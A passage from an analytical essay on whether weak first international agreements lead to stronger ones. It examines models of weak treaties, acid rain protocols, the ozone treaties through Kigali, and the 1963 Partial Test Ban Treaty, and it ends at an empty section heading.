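An empty institution is designed to do nothing, whereas a shadow solution can include real but inadequate action, like the 10 percent cut in the earlier example. An empty institution can still look much like a stepping stone, because it brings the same officials together every year, as does the kind of standing forum that Fearon thought could help governments bargain. If its mandate rules out stronger proposals, or the same governments always refer them for further study, the institution is probably serving the purpose that Dimitrov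 describes.

It is harder to prove that governments designed an institution to be useless, because a powerless one may be a compromise between governments that wanted a powerful body and governments that wanted none. As with Gardiner's theory, the institution can have prolonged inaction only if governments would have adopted some policy without it. If they would have done nothing anyway, it has only hidden their inaction.

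### Why elections may favour weak treaties

In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020), the economists Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad model incumbents who negotiate environmental treaties while hoping to win re-election. In the model, these leaders tend to sign treaties that are more ambitious than they would choose without an election, but also weak, meaning that their countries may not carry them out in full. The model does not assume that anyone intends to prevent policy.

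In a simplified example, a treaty commits a country to a large cut that costs 12, in return for cuts by other countries. The country's own cut is worth 10 to the incumbent, 4 to her challenger and 9 to the voter who will decide the election. The penalty for breaking the treaty is 5. The incumbent would lose 2 by complying and 5 by breaking the treaty, so she would comply. The challenger would lose 8 by complying, so he would break the treaty and lose 5 instead. The deciding voter would lose 3 if the country complied and 5 if it didn't, which is a reason to vote for the incumbent.

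Now suppose the treaty requires half the cut at half the cost, everyone values it half as much, and the penalty is the same. The incumbent would lose 1 by complying and the challenger would lose 4, so both would comply, and the treaty would no longer give the voter a reason to prefer one of them. The same is true if the treaty requires the full cut but the penalty is 9. An incumbent who wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to choose the large target and the small penalty.

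If the incumbent has a 60 percent chance of winning, the country will make 60 percent of the promised cut on average, which is less than it would make with the strong penalty but more than it would make under the half-sized treaty. So an ambitious treaty that depends on an election is not always worse than a modest one that both parties will honour. But if the incumbent loses, the country will not make the cut, and she has passed up the penalty that would have removed this risk.

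Battaglini and Harstad also argue that such leaders may rely too much on investment in green technology, and too little on sanctions, to make their promises credible. Their explanation applies to countries with competitive elections. Governments that don't face such elections also sign weak treaties, presumably for other reasons.

### Why good compliance can mislead

Governments often comply with weak agreements, which can make the agreements seem more successful than they are. Downs and colleagues compare this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in another that has made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Orchestras in both districts make few, although hers rehearse 75 percent less. She concludes that rehearsals waste money, but her orchestras may have switched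 to easier pieces.

Governments also choose which parts of a problem to address, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues cite SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It limited launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could comply while carrying out much of what they had planned.

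Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because a party usually has more to gain by cheating on them. In one example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to reduce them. If each threatens to suspend the agreement for two periods after a violation, they can sustain a 5 percent reduction. Larger reductions need longer suspensions, and even the threat of ending the agreement for good cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent.

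Scholars had concluded from good compliance that governments could go further without more enforcement. Downs and colleagues thought this advice would confine governments to shallow agreements. Their example was the oil that tankers discharged at sea, which governments tried to limit between 1954 and 1978 with little success. Tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The penalties were not the only improvement, because equipment is also easier to inspect than discharges at sea.

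In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, George Downs (1998) found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. Differences in enforcement can therefore account statistically for about 55 percent of the variation in depth (0.74 squared). This doesn't show that stronger enforcement would make a shallow agreement deeper, since governments that are serious about a problem may ask for both.

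Downs also questioned whether lenient agreements reliably draw their members into deeper cooperation through discussion and shared information. He thought data from 21 environmental agreements cast doubt on this, and that changes in relative prices seemed to matter more. But he did not regard a weak start as a sign of bad faith. Early agreements in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, often did little more than state principles or set up forums, and he thought such agreements were the easiest to reach while governments still distrusted one another.

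Downs and his colleagues therefore agree with the incrementalists about where cooperation may begin, but disagree with some of them about how it continues. In world trade, governments added stronger enforcement as their commitments deepened. Under the old rules, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members had used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. A weak environmental treaty could follow a similar course, but good compliance with its early terms would not show whether its members were willing to accept stronger enforcement.

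### Starting with a few committed countries

Downs and colleagues suggested in 1996 that it might be better to restrict membership to countries that would seldom need to break the rules, although debates about first steps often assume that almost every country has to take part from the beginning. Those countries could set a higher standard and enforce it, which might more than make up for the absence of the others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) developed the idea in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, where they proposed "sequential construction", in which a few committed countries make a deep agreement and then admit others over time.

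Suppose five countries of equal size are willing to cut a pollutant by 40, 35, 30, 15 and 5 percent. If all five must agree on a common target, it cannot exceed 5 percent. If the first three begin without the others, they can agree on 30 percent. Even if the other two do nothing, the average cut across the five countries is 18 percent.

The country that prefers 15 percent must then either accept the 30 percent target or stay outside, and it will join if membership is worth the extra cost. Once inside, it might like to lower the target, but it can't if the rules require the founders' consent. The order of joining and the voting rules preserve a level of cooperation that the five would never have chosen together. Downs and colleagues argued that this could greatly reduce the usual trade-off between the number of members and the depth of an agreement. They examined the idea using the history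 of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

The method works best when a group can keep its benefits from outsiders, as the European Union does by reserving the full advantages of its market for members. But a country that stays out of a pollution agreement still gets cleaner air, and its factories may win business from competitors that have to pay for the cuts. The founders may therefore have to tie membership to something else, such as access to trade, as Gardiner also wanted a climate treaty to do.

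Some dangers also can't be addressed unless particular countries take part. Gardiner insists on including every large emitter because any one of them could undo the efforts of the rest. If the countries that prefer 15 and 5 percent produce most of the pollution, three enthusiastic founders will achieve little without them. In 1996, Downs and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether governments must sometimes choose between dealing aggressively with a problem and building a wide community of states.

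## Acid rain and the ozone layer: framework treaties followed by binding cuts

Defenders of weak first agreements most often point to two environmental cases, acid rain in Europe and damage to the ozone layer. In both, governments first signed a framework convention that set no limits on pollution, and within a few years they added protocols with binding cuts. Pollution then fell a great deal. Although these cases can't be used to judge how often framework conventions succeed, because people cite them for having turned out well, they can show how such a convention might help and what else was happening at the time.

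### A convention without targets

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which can drift for hundreds of miles before it comes down as acid. According to IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, the prevailing winds of the 1970s carried a disproportionate share of this pollution to countries that produced little of it. Norway and Sweden, whose lakes were losing their fish, wanted binding cuts, but large polluters, including Britain and West Germany, refused. In 1979, governments on both sides of the Cold War settled for the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Its parties promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible", without numerical targets or deadlines.

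Governments then disagreed about how serious acid rain was and whether it called for strong regulation. Bodansky and Diringer (2010) write in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* that the convention offered monitoring and research instead of cuts. They argue that this work reduced the uncertainty, helped convince governments that they had to act, and so paved the way for detailed protocols.

Under the shared monitoring programme, known as EMEP, stations across Europe measure pollutants in the air and rain by common methods, and governments report their countries' emissions. Modellers combine these figures with weather records to estimate how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country. Officials nicknamed the resulting table the "blame matrix". Governments could still dispute the damage, but they could no longer easily deny that their sulphur was crossing borders. EMEP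 began two years before the convention, which gave it a permanent basis in a treaty, and a 1984 protocol gave it regular funding.

### The 30 percent club

In March 1984, ten countries meeting in Ottawa promised to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30 percent by 1993. A meeting of ministers in Munich that June brought the number of countries to 18, according to *Looking back over 40 years*, a timeline from the Swedish environmental group AirClim. In July 1985, 21 countries signed the Helsinki Protocol, which made the 30 percent cut binding and measured it from 1980 levels. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign.

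In *European acid rain*, Levy (1993) called this method "tote-board diplomacy", after the racecourse display that shows how much people have bet on each horse. In his account, the protocols worked less as regulations than as a public record of which governments had promised what. Nobody could punish a country for staying out, but its neighbours and its own campaigners could see that it had and embarrass it. The club doubled in size in 16 months, which fits his account.

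The move from the acid rain convention to binding cuts can also be explained by West Germany's change of position. West Germany had opposed cuts in 1979, but after foresters reported widespread damage to German forests in the early 1980s, it imposed strict limits on its own power stations. It then had a reason to want its competitors to bear the same costs. AirClim notes that the European Commission's 1983 proposal for a directive on large combustion plants was evidently influenced by the German law. West Germany's new position made a binding protocol much easier to reach, and it resulted more from the forest damage at home than from the convention.

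By 1993, every party to the Helsinki Protocol had met the target, and together they had cut their emissions by more than half. As Downs and colleagues warned, such high compliance may only mean that the target required little.

### Whether the Helsinki Protocol cut emissions

To judge whether the protocol had any depth, researchers have to estimate what its parties would have emitted without it. Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, modelled how much each country would want to cut, allowing for voluntary action and action under a treaty. The model adjusts for where the pollutant falls, because some of a country's sulphur lands at home, which gives it a selfish reason to cut. They tested the model on 25 European countries, for sulphur and for the nitrogen oxides covered by a 1988 protocol. It explained the sulphur cuts well and the nitrogen cuts less well, perhaps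 because a government can control a few hundred power stations more easily than millions of cars. Later researchers have read these results, like Levy's, as evidence that the Helsinki Protocol led countries to cut sulphur further than they would have without it.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that countries had chosen whether to join. Suppose emissions in countries that ratified a protocol fell by 20 percent in the five years before it and by 25 percent in the five years after, while emissions elsewhere fell by 5 percent and then 10 percent. Comparing only the later period would suggest that the protocol reduced emissions by an extra 15 percentage points. But the gap was already 15 points before the protocol, and the reductions in both groups then grew by 5 points, so these figures give no evidence that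 the protocol had an effect.

Ringquist and Kostadinova used methods developed for evaluating public programmes such as job training, where the people who enrol also differ from those who don't. They concluded that countries that ratified the protocol had reduced their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

Later work has not settled the question. One researcher used a newer global dataset to estimate what would have happened without ratification, and found that the protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds had all led to sizeable cuts. An analysis of 50 countries that matched ratifying countries with similar ones that had not ratified found an effect for the nitrogen protocol but none for Helsinki.

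If Levy is right, the 30 percent club also put pressure on countries outside it, so comparing members with non-members could understate the protocol's effect. Britain never signed, but its emissions also fell considerably after 1980. If embarrassment caused some of that fall, these comparisons would count a success of the protocol as evidence against it. The studies also measure only whether the protocol reduced emissions. Even if it changed no country's emissions, it might have made a better protocol easier to negotiate.

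### Critical loads and unequal cuts

The 30 percent figure was not based on how much pollution lakes and forests could tolerate. In 1986, a Nordic Council report set out *critical loads* for sulphur and nitrogen, the amounts of each that an area can receive without observable harm. These loads vary from place to place because only some soils can neutralise acid. Governments could now say how large the cuts in an agreement would have to be to prevent harm.

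Critical loads also made uniform cuts look wasteful. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake district with a critical load of 30 units receives 40 percent of the first country's sulphur and 10 percent of the second's, or 50 units in all. If both countries cut by the same percentage, each has to cut 40 percent, or 80 units between them. If only the first country cuts, 50 units is enough. When each unit costs the same to remove, the unequal plan costs almost 40 percent less.

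Working this out for a continent requires a map of critical loads, EMEP's estimates of where the sulphur goes, and the cost of cleaning up in each country. IIASA combined them in a computer model called RAINS, which negotiators could use to compare plans. IIASA had members from both East and West, which probably made its figures easier for both sides to accept.

Governments used this method for the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. It aimed to close much of the gap between the sulphur an area received and its critical load. According to Patt's *Transboundary air pollution*, Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87 percent and Greece by only 4 percent, and many countries accepted much larger cuts than their neighbours without compensation. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 extended the approach to several pollutants, with national ceilings for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides,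 volatile organic compounds and ammonia.

AirClim's *European emission trends updated* reports that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell 87 percent, from about 53 million tonnes in 1980 to 6.7 million in 2014. The protocols account for only part of this drop. Many countries also switched from coal to natural gas, France built nuclear power stations, heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989, and European Union members had to obey EU laws on power stations.

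### Vienna and Montreal

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are long-lived chemicals that manufacturers had used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone over and over. Chemists warned of this in 1974.

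In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It required them to cooperate on research and observation, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but set no limit on any chemical.

The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had proposed adding a protocol to restrict CFCs in aerosol sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done. The United States had banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and the Community already had a cap, which left its factories room to produce more. They could not agree, so they signed the convention without a protocol, along with a resolution that asked the United Nations Environment Programme to continue the talks and aim for a protocol by 1987.

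We therefore know more about the alternative here than in most cases, because governments had proposed a stricter text and it failed before they settled for the weaker one. The aerosol plan would have required real changes in Europe, but it was much narrower than the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987. The protocol required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, whatever the chemicals were used for.

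A 50 percent cut was substantial, but it was not enough to solve the problem. CFCs last for decades, so chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere even with emissions halved. The agreement became strong only when governments decided to end CFC production.

| Year | Decision | Main requirement | How it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research, observation and exchange of information | Ratification |
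| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve five CFCs by the end of the 1990s | Ratification |
| 1990 | London meeting | End CFCs by 2000 | Adjustment for chemicals already covered, ratification for new ones |
| 1992 | Copenhagen meeting | End CFCs by 1996 | Adjustment for chemicals already covered, ratification for new ones |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cut hydrofluorocarbons by 80 percent by 2047 | Ratification |

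The deadlines for CFCs in the table applied to industrialised countries. Developing countries with low consumption had ten years longer.

### How governments tightened the limits

Bodansky and Diringer single out the protocol's *adjustment procedure*, which allows the parties to tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. Expert panels inform these decisions by reviewing the science and the available technology at least every four years. The parties must first seek consensus, which they have always reached in practice. If they failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. Since 1990, that majority has had to include majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The new limit binds every party six months after official notice, including any that voted against it, without further ratification.

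The last point matters because the process can stall whenever a new ratification is required. If a new limit needs ten countries to ratify it, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten will ratify is about 35 percent. The procedure cannot be used to add a new chemical, which requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. But governments that signed in 1987 had accepted that they might later have to do more than the text required.

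A government that dislikes an adjustment can still withdraw from the protocol, but it would then face trade restrictions. The protocol first banned its parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later from exporting the chemicals to them. Parties also had to stop buying products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-parties.

Suppose a country saves 6 units a year by staying out of the Montreal Protocol, and loses 1 unit for every tenth of the world market that closes to its goods. It does better outside until the parties make up more than 60 percent of the market. If it then joins, the market shrinks further for the countries still outside. The protocol could not take effect until countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members could expect the group to be large from the start.

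Trade restrictions alone did not bring in China and India, whose growing production of refrigerators could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The initial budget was 160 million dollars over three years, to rise to 240 million if China and India joined. The Fund had brought in both countries by 1992, which a statement of principle could not have done.

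The arrangement still depends on what donors will pay. The Fund received a record 965 million dollars for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that developing countries would need between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars for the following three years. In November 2026, the parties approved 695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), which would be 28 percent less than the amount for 2024 to 2026.

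With the Kigali Amendment, governments extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol's success had contributed to the problem, because many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with HFCs. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) counted 164 ratifications and expected the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets.

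### How far the ozone layer has recovered

KT Press reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next edition has been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

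The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to unusual weather and still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. Its scientists estimated that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at the peak they reached in 2000.

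Monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since 2012 and seemed to come from East Asia. Journalists and other investigators traced them to small factories in eastern China. Emissions then fell, apparently after a Chinese crackdown. Scientists had feared that the emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years, but later estimated that they had probably delayed it by about one year, according to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023). They added that any CFC-11 still trapped in foam insulation could lengthen the delay.

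The protocol's exemption for chemicals used as raw material for other chemicals may do more damage. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that assumption. Such use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to the study's figures as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

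### The ozone hole, DuPont and other explanations

Scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, that ozone over their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. NASA satellites then showed that the thinning covered all of Antarctica. The year's lowest reading had dropped from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). Before 1979, scientists had never observed a value below 220.

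The ozone hole frightened the public and made delay harder to defend, so it probably sped up the talks. But when governments met in Montreal that September, an aircraft expedition was still gathering the decisive evidence of the hole's cause, and its scientists announced their findings after the signing. That evidence can therefore help explain the complete phase-out agreed in London in 1990, but not the 50 percent cut agreed in Montreal.

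Industry's position changed over the same years. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed regulation. In September 1986, it said it would support international limits, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market made them worthwhile. American producers also feared that their government would regulate them while foreign competitors went unregulated, so they preferred rules that covered everyone. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

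Critics of the stepping-stone view can argue, with some justification, that governments acted once the largest producer stood to gain from new products, but government action also influenced producers. Few firms would spend heavily on a more expensive substitute while CFCs remained legal and cheap. DuPont made its 1988 announcement after governments had signed a treaty that guaranteed a shrinking market for CFCs, and two years before they agreed to end production. Because the Montreal Protocol was already binding, this is evidence that a first real cut can lead to a larger one, but it is only weak evidence about what a convention with no cuts can do.

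### What the two conventions added

The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so its legal duties can't have produced the protocol. The resolution that governments adopted alongside the convention is a more likely cause, since it gave negotiators a mandate and a target date, and led to workshops where the two sides could examine each other's proposals before they bargained again. But the United Nations Environment Programme had started the talks in the early 1980s and would probably have continued them without a convention.

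In the earlier example, countries had a 5 percent chance each year of reaching a strong agreement. If they reached one within five years, an observer who had put the probability that the weak agreement helped at 50 percent would raise it to about 77 percent. The ozone parties took five years to get from Vienna to London. But the calculation assumes nothing else changed the odds, and the discovery of the ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes clearly did. The Vienna Convention may have brought the Montreal Protocol forward by some months or helped keep the talks together, but it is hard to credit it with more.

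There is a better case that the acid rain convention helped bring about later cuts. Governments could not have set unequal cuts in 1994 without many years of comparable measurements and an agreed estimate of where each country's sulphur fell. Some of that work had begun before 1979, and scientists might have continued it without a treaty. But without some agreement, it would have been difficult to sustain a permanent, regularly funded programme through the Cold War, with communist and capitalist governments accepting the same figures. The convention mainly helped governments design the later cuts, while damage to German forests seems to have done more to make them willing to cut.

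There are also signs of the delay that Gardiner would expect. In the early 1980s, British and American officials argued that they needed more research before they could justify cuts, and a convention devoted to research made that argument easier to defend. The research later weakened the argument, and Britain, which had refused to promise a 30 percent cut in 1985, signed the 1994 protocol and agreed to cut its sulphur emissions by 80 percent by 2010.

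## Nuclear tests: the partial ban of 1963 and the wait for a full one

Governments took 33 years to get from a binding ban on some nuclear tests to a treaty banning the rest, whereas on acid rain and ozone they agreed on binding cuts within six years of signing conventions that had none. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris left the country. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* quotes President Kennedy calling the treaty "an important first step". In the preamble, the three governments promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests.

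### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

The public campaign against nuclear testing began with fallout. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The historian Boyer (1984) recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. The three nuclear powers had stopped testing in November 1958 while they tried to negotiate a permanent and complete ban.

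The two sides could not agree on how to detect secret tests. Tests in the air leave traces that other countries can detect from a distance, but an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors might still have to visit the site to confirm that a suspicious tremor was a test.

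*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the argument through declassified American documents. The Americans insisted on inspections, partly because President Eisenhower hoped they would open up Soviet society. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected spying, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The dispute worsened in early 1959, when the Americans announced that earthquakes would be much harder to tell from tests than the Geneva experts had thought. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that it took several years for anyone to find the error.

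The two sides then bargained over how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans started at about 20, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, and later treated eight to ten as sufficient. Their lowest formal offer was seven, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev usually offered three. He withdrew the offer in late 1961, then suggested two or three again in December 1962.

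Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Their chance of finding at least one test is 14 percent with three inspections, 31 percent with seven, and 68 percent with 20. Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have used intelligence reports to decide where to look. Some American officials thought that even an imperfect system would deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one that could not be evaded.

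The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Americans had suggested such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Once he accepted it, the negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, and he was unlikely to get them if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, testified against the treaty. In April 1963, the Chiefs had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Their position on the finished treaty, dated 12 August, appears in the U.S. State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They accepted it on the understanding that the government would adopt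 four safeguards:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground test programmes
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

The Chiefs' most serious worry was that the treaty would cause "euphoria" in the West and make it less willing to pay for defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the safeguards were key to winning over the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The administration therefore secured a partial ban by committing to a large programme of the tests that the ban allowed.

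Testing continued at a high rate. The totals below come from the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* and cover all countries.

| Years | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–58 | 223 | 21 | 244 |
| 1959–63 | 183 | 119 | 302 |
| 1964–68 | 22 | 315 | 337 |
| 1969–73 | 29 | 260 | 289 |
| 1974–78 | 16 | 254 | 270 |

Boyer points out that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The totals were 229 and 153, but the three powers had suspended testing for more than half of the earlier period. The United States was also already moving its tests underground, where it conducted 57 of its 96 tests in 1962. The Soviet Union had to change more, since it had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty and conducted 494 afterwards.

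So the treaty didn't reduce the number of tests, but the figures can't show that it increased them, because without it the Chiefs would presumably have pressed for just as many, some of them in the open air. Burr and Montford make the narrower criticism that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. A critic in The New York Review of Books called it "a bonanza for the military", because engineers learned to do underground almost everything that scientists had once thought possible only in the atmosphere. Engineers used underground tests to perfect missiles that carry several warheads.

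### Fallout and the loss of public pressure

Critics of the treaty also argue that removing a visible harm removes the pressure for a full solution. Suppose a government values atmospheric tests at 6 but counts the public anger they cause as a harm of 10, with 8 over fallout and 2 over the arms race. It would rather stop testing. But if it can test underground, where the tests are worth 5 and only the harm of 2 remains, it gains 3 by testing and has no reason to stop.

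There is good evidence that public concern in the United States fell. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 came to one. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change as early as January 1964 and attributed it to the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the treaty and signs of better relations with Moscow.

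The timing was different elsewhere. The historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) reports that about 200,000 people in 13 countries joined antinuclear marches at Easter 1962, and half a million in 20 countries marched in 1964, the year after the treaty. The movement almost vanished later in the decade, when the Vietnam War had become many protesters' main cause. Some activists were also exhausted, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. Boyer gives further reasons, including enthusiasm for nuclear power and the growing complexity of nuclear strategy, which left ordinary people feeling unable to judge it. But he puts the appearance of progress first, and adds that the weapons came to seem unreal once the tests were out of sight.

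Protest had influenced policy before 1963. Kennedy put off atmospheric tests for eight months after antinuclear campaigning revived, according to the History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited campaign groups rather than arms control officials in the government with persuading the president to support the treaty.

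Officials on both sides also behaved as if visible fallout could still endanger testing. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, which arguably broke the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, show that the two governments mostly kept their complaints about each other's leaks private. In 1971, an American diplomat told a British colleague that the United States wanted the Soviets to contain their tests better, partly to limit opposition to "all nuclear testing". In 1970, a test in Nevada called Baneberry had sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air and made front-page news. The United States stopped underground testing for six months and resumed after working out how to contain the explosions.

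It's reasonable to infer that the loss of public pressure delayed a full ban, since leaders had responded to protest before and officials later took care not to provoke more. But campaigners had been objecting to tests since the mid-1950s without getting the two sides to agree on inspections, and many of their supporters may have cared mainly about fallout. Experiments can isolate whether a partial measure lowers support for a full one, which the history of the 1960s can't do.

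### The road to the 1996 treaty

The partial ban did a great deal of good even if it led to nothing else. A 2001 American government study, cited by Burr and Montford, tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. After 1963, none of the three original parties tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign and conducted 69 atmospheric tests between them, but France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. They may have been responding to a standard they had never formally accepted, as scholars of norms would expect. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who in 1975 called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

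The partial ban is less closely linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them. St. Louis Public Radio (2013) says that the ban helped lead to the treaty, and the treaty's preamble recalls the promise made in 1963 to seek an end to all tests. But the superpowers already wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In August 1962, the American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that both their countries would be better off if no other country got it. The partial ban was also a poor barrier to new nuclear powers. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and American intelligence analysts concluded that year that neither cost nor geology would stop a newcomer from testing underground.

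Governments then showed little urgency about the next step, which was also Gardiner's complaint about Kyoto. The National Security Archive finds no serious attempt to revive the full ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. In 1974, Richard Nixon had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. He accepted it because Moscow kept asking for a full ban, which the Pentagon opposed. This is close to what critics describe, a weak agreement offered in place of a strong one, though Nixon was unlikely to agree to a full ban anyway. Carter tried to negotiate a full ban, but the Pentagon's doubts and Cold War tensions stalled the talks.

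The partial ban also did less to prepare for its successor than the acid rain convention did. It set up no common monitoring, because it left out the tests that were hard to detect, though the fourth safeguard encouraged the United States to improve its own detection. In 1976, an international Group of Scientific Experts began to study how to monitor a full ban, and its work later contributed to the 1996 treaty. Governments have since built most of a worldwide network of more than 300 stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material.

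The 1963 treaty offered one direct route to a full ban, since its parties could amend it to cover underground tests. Some of them proposed this in 1988, which led to a conference in 1991, but the United States strongly opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. An amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, so the United States could block it alone. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure gives no single country such a veto.

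The Cold War was ending by then. The Soviet Union stopped testing after 1990 and the United States after September 1992. Talks on a full ban began in 1994, and governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The change in relations between the superpowers explains the timing better than anything in the 1963 treaty, though campaigners and other governments could hold the superpowers to their promise to keep negotiating.

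### Why the 1996 treaty is not in force

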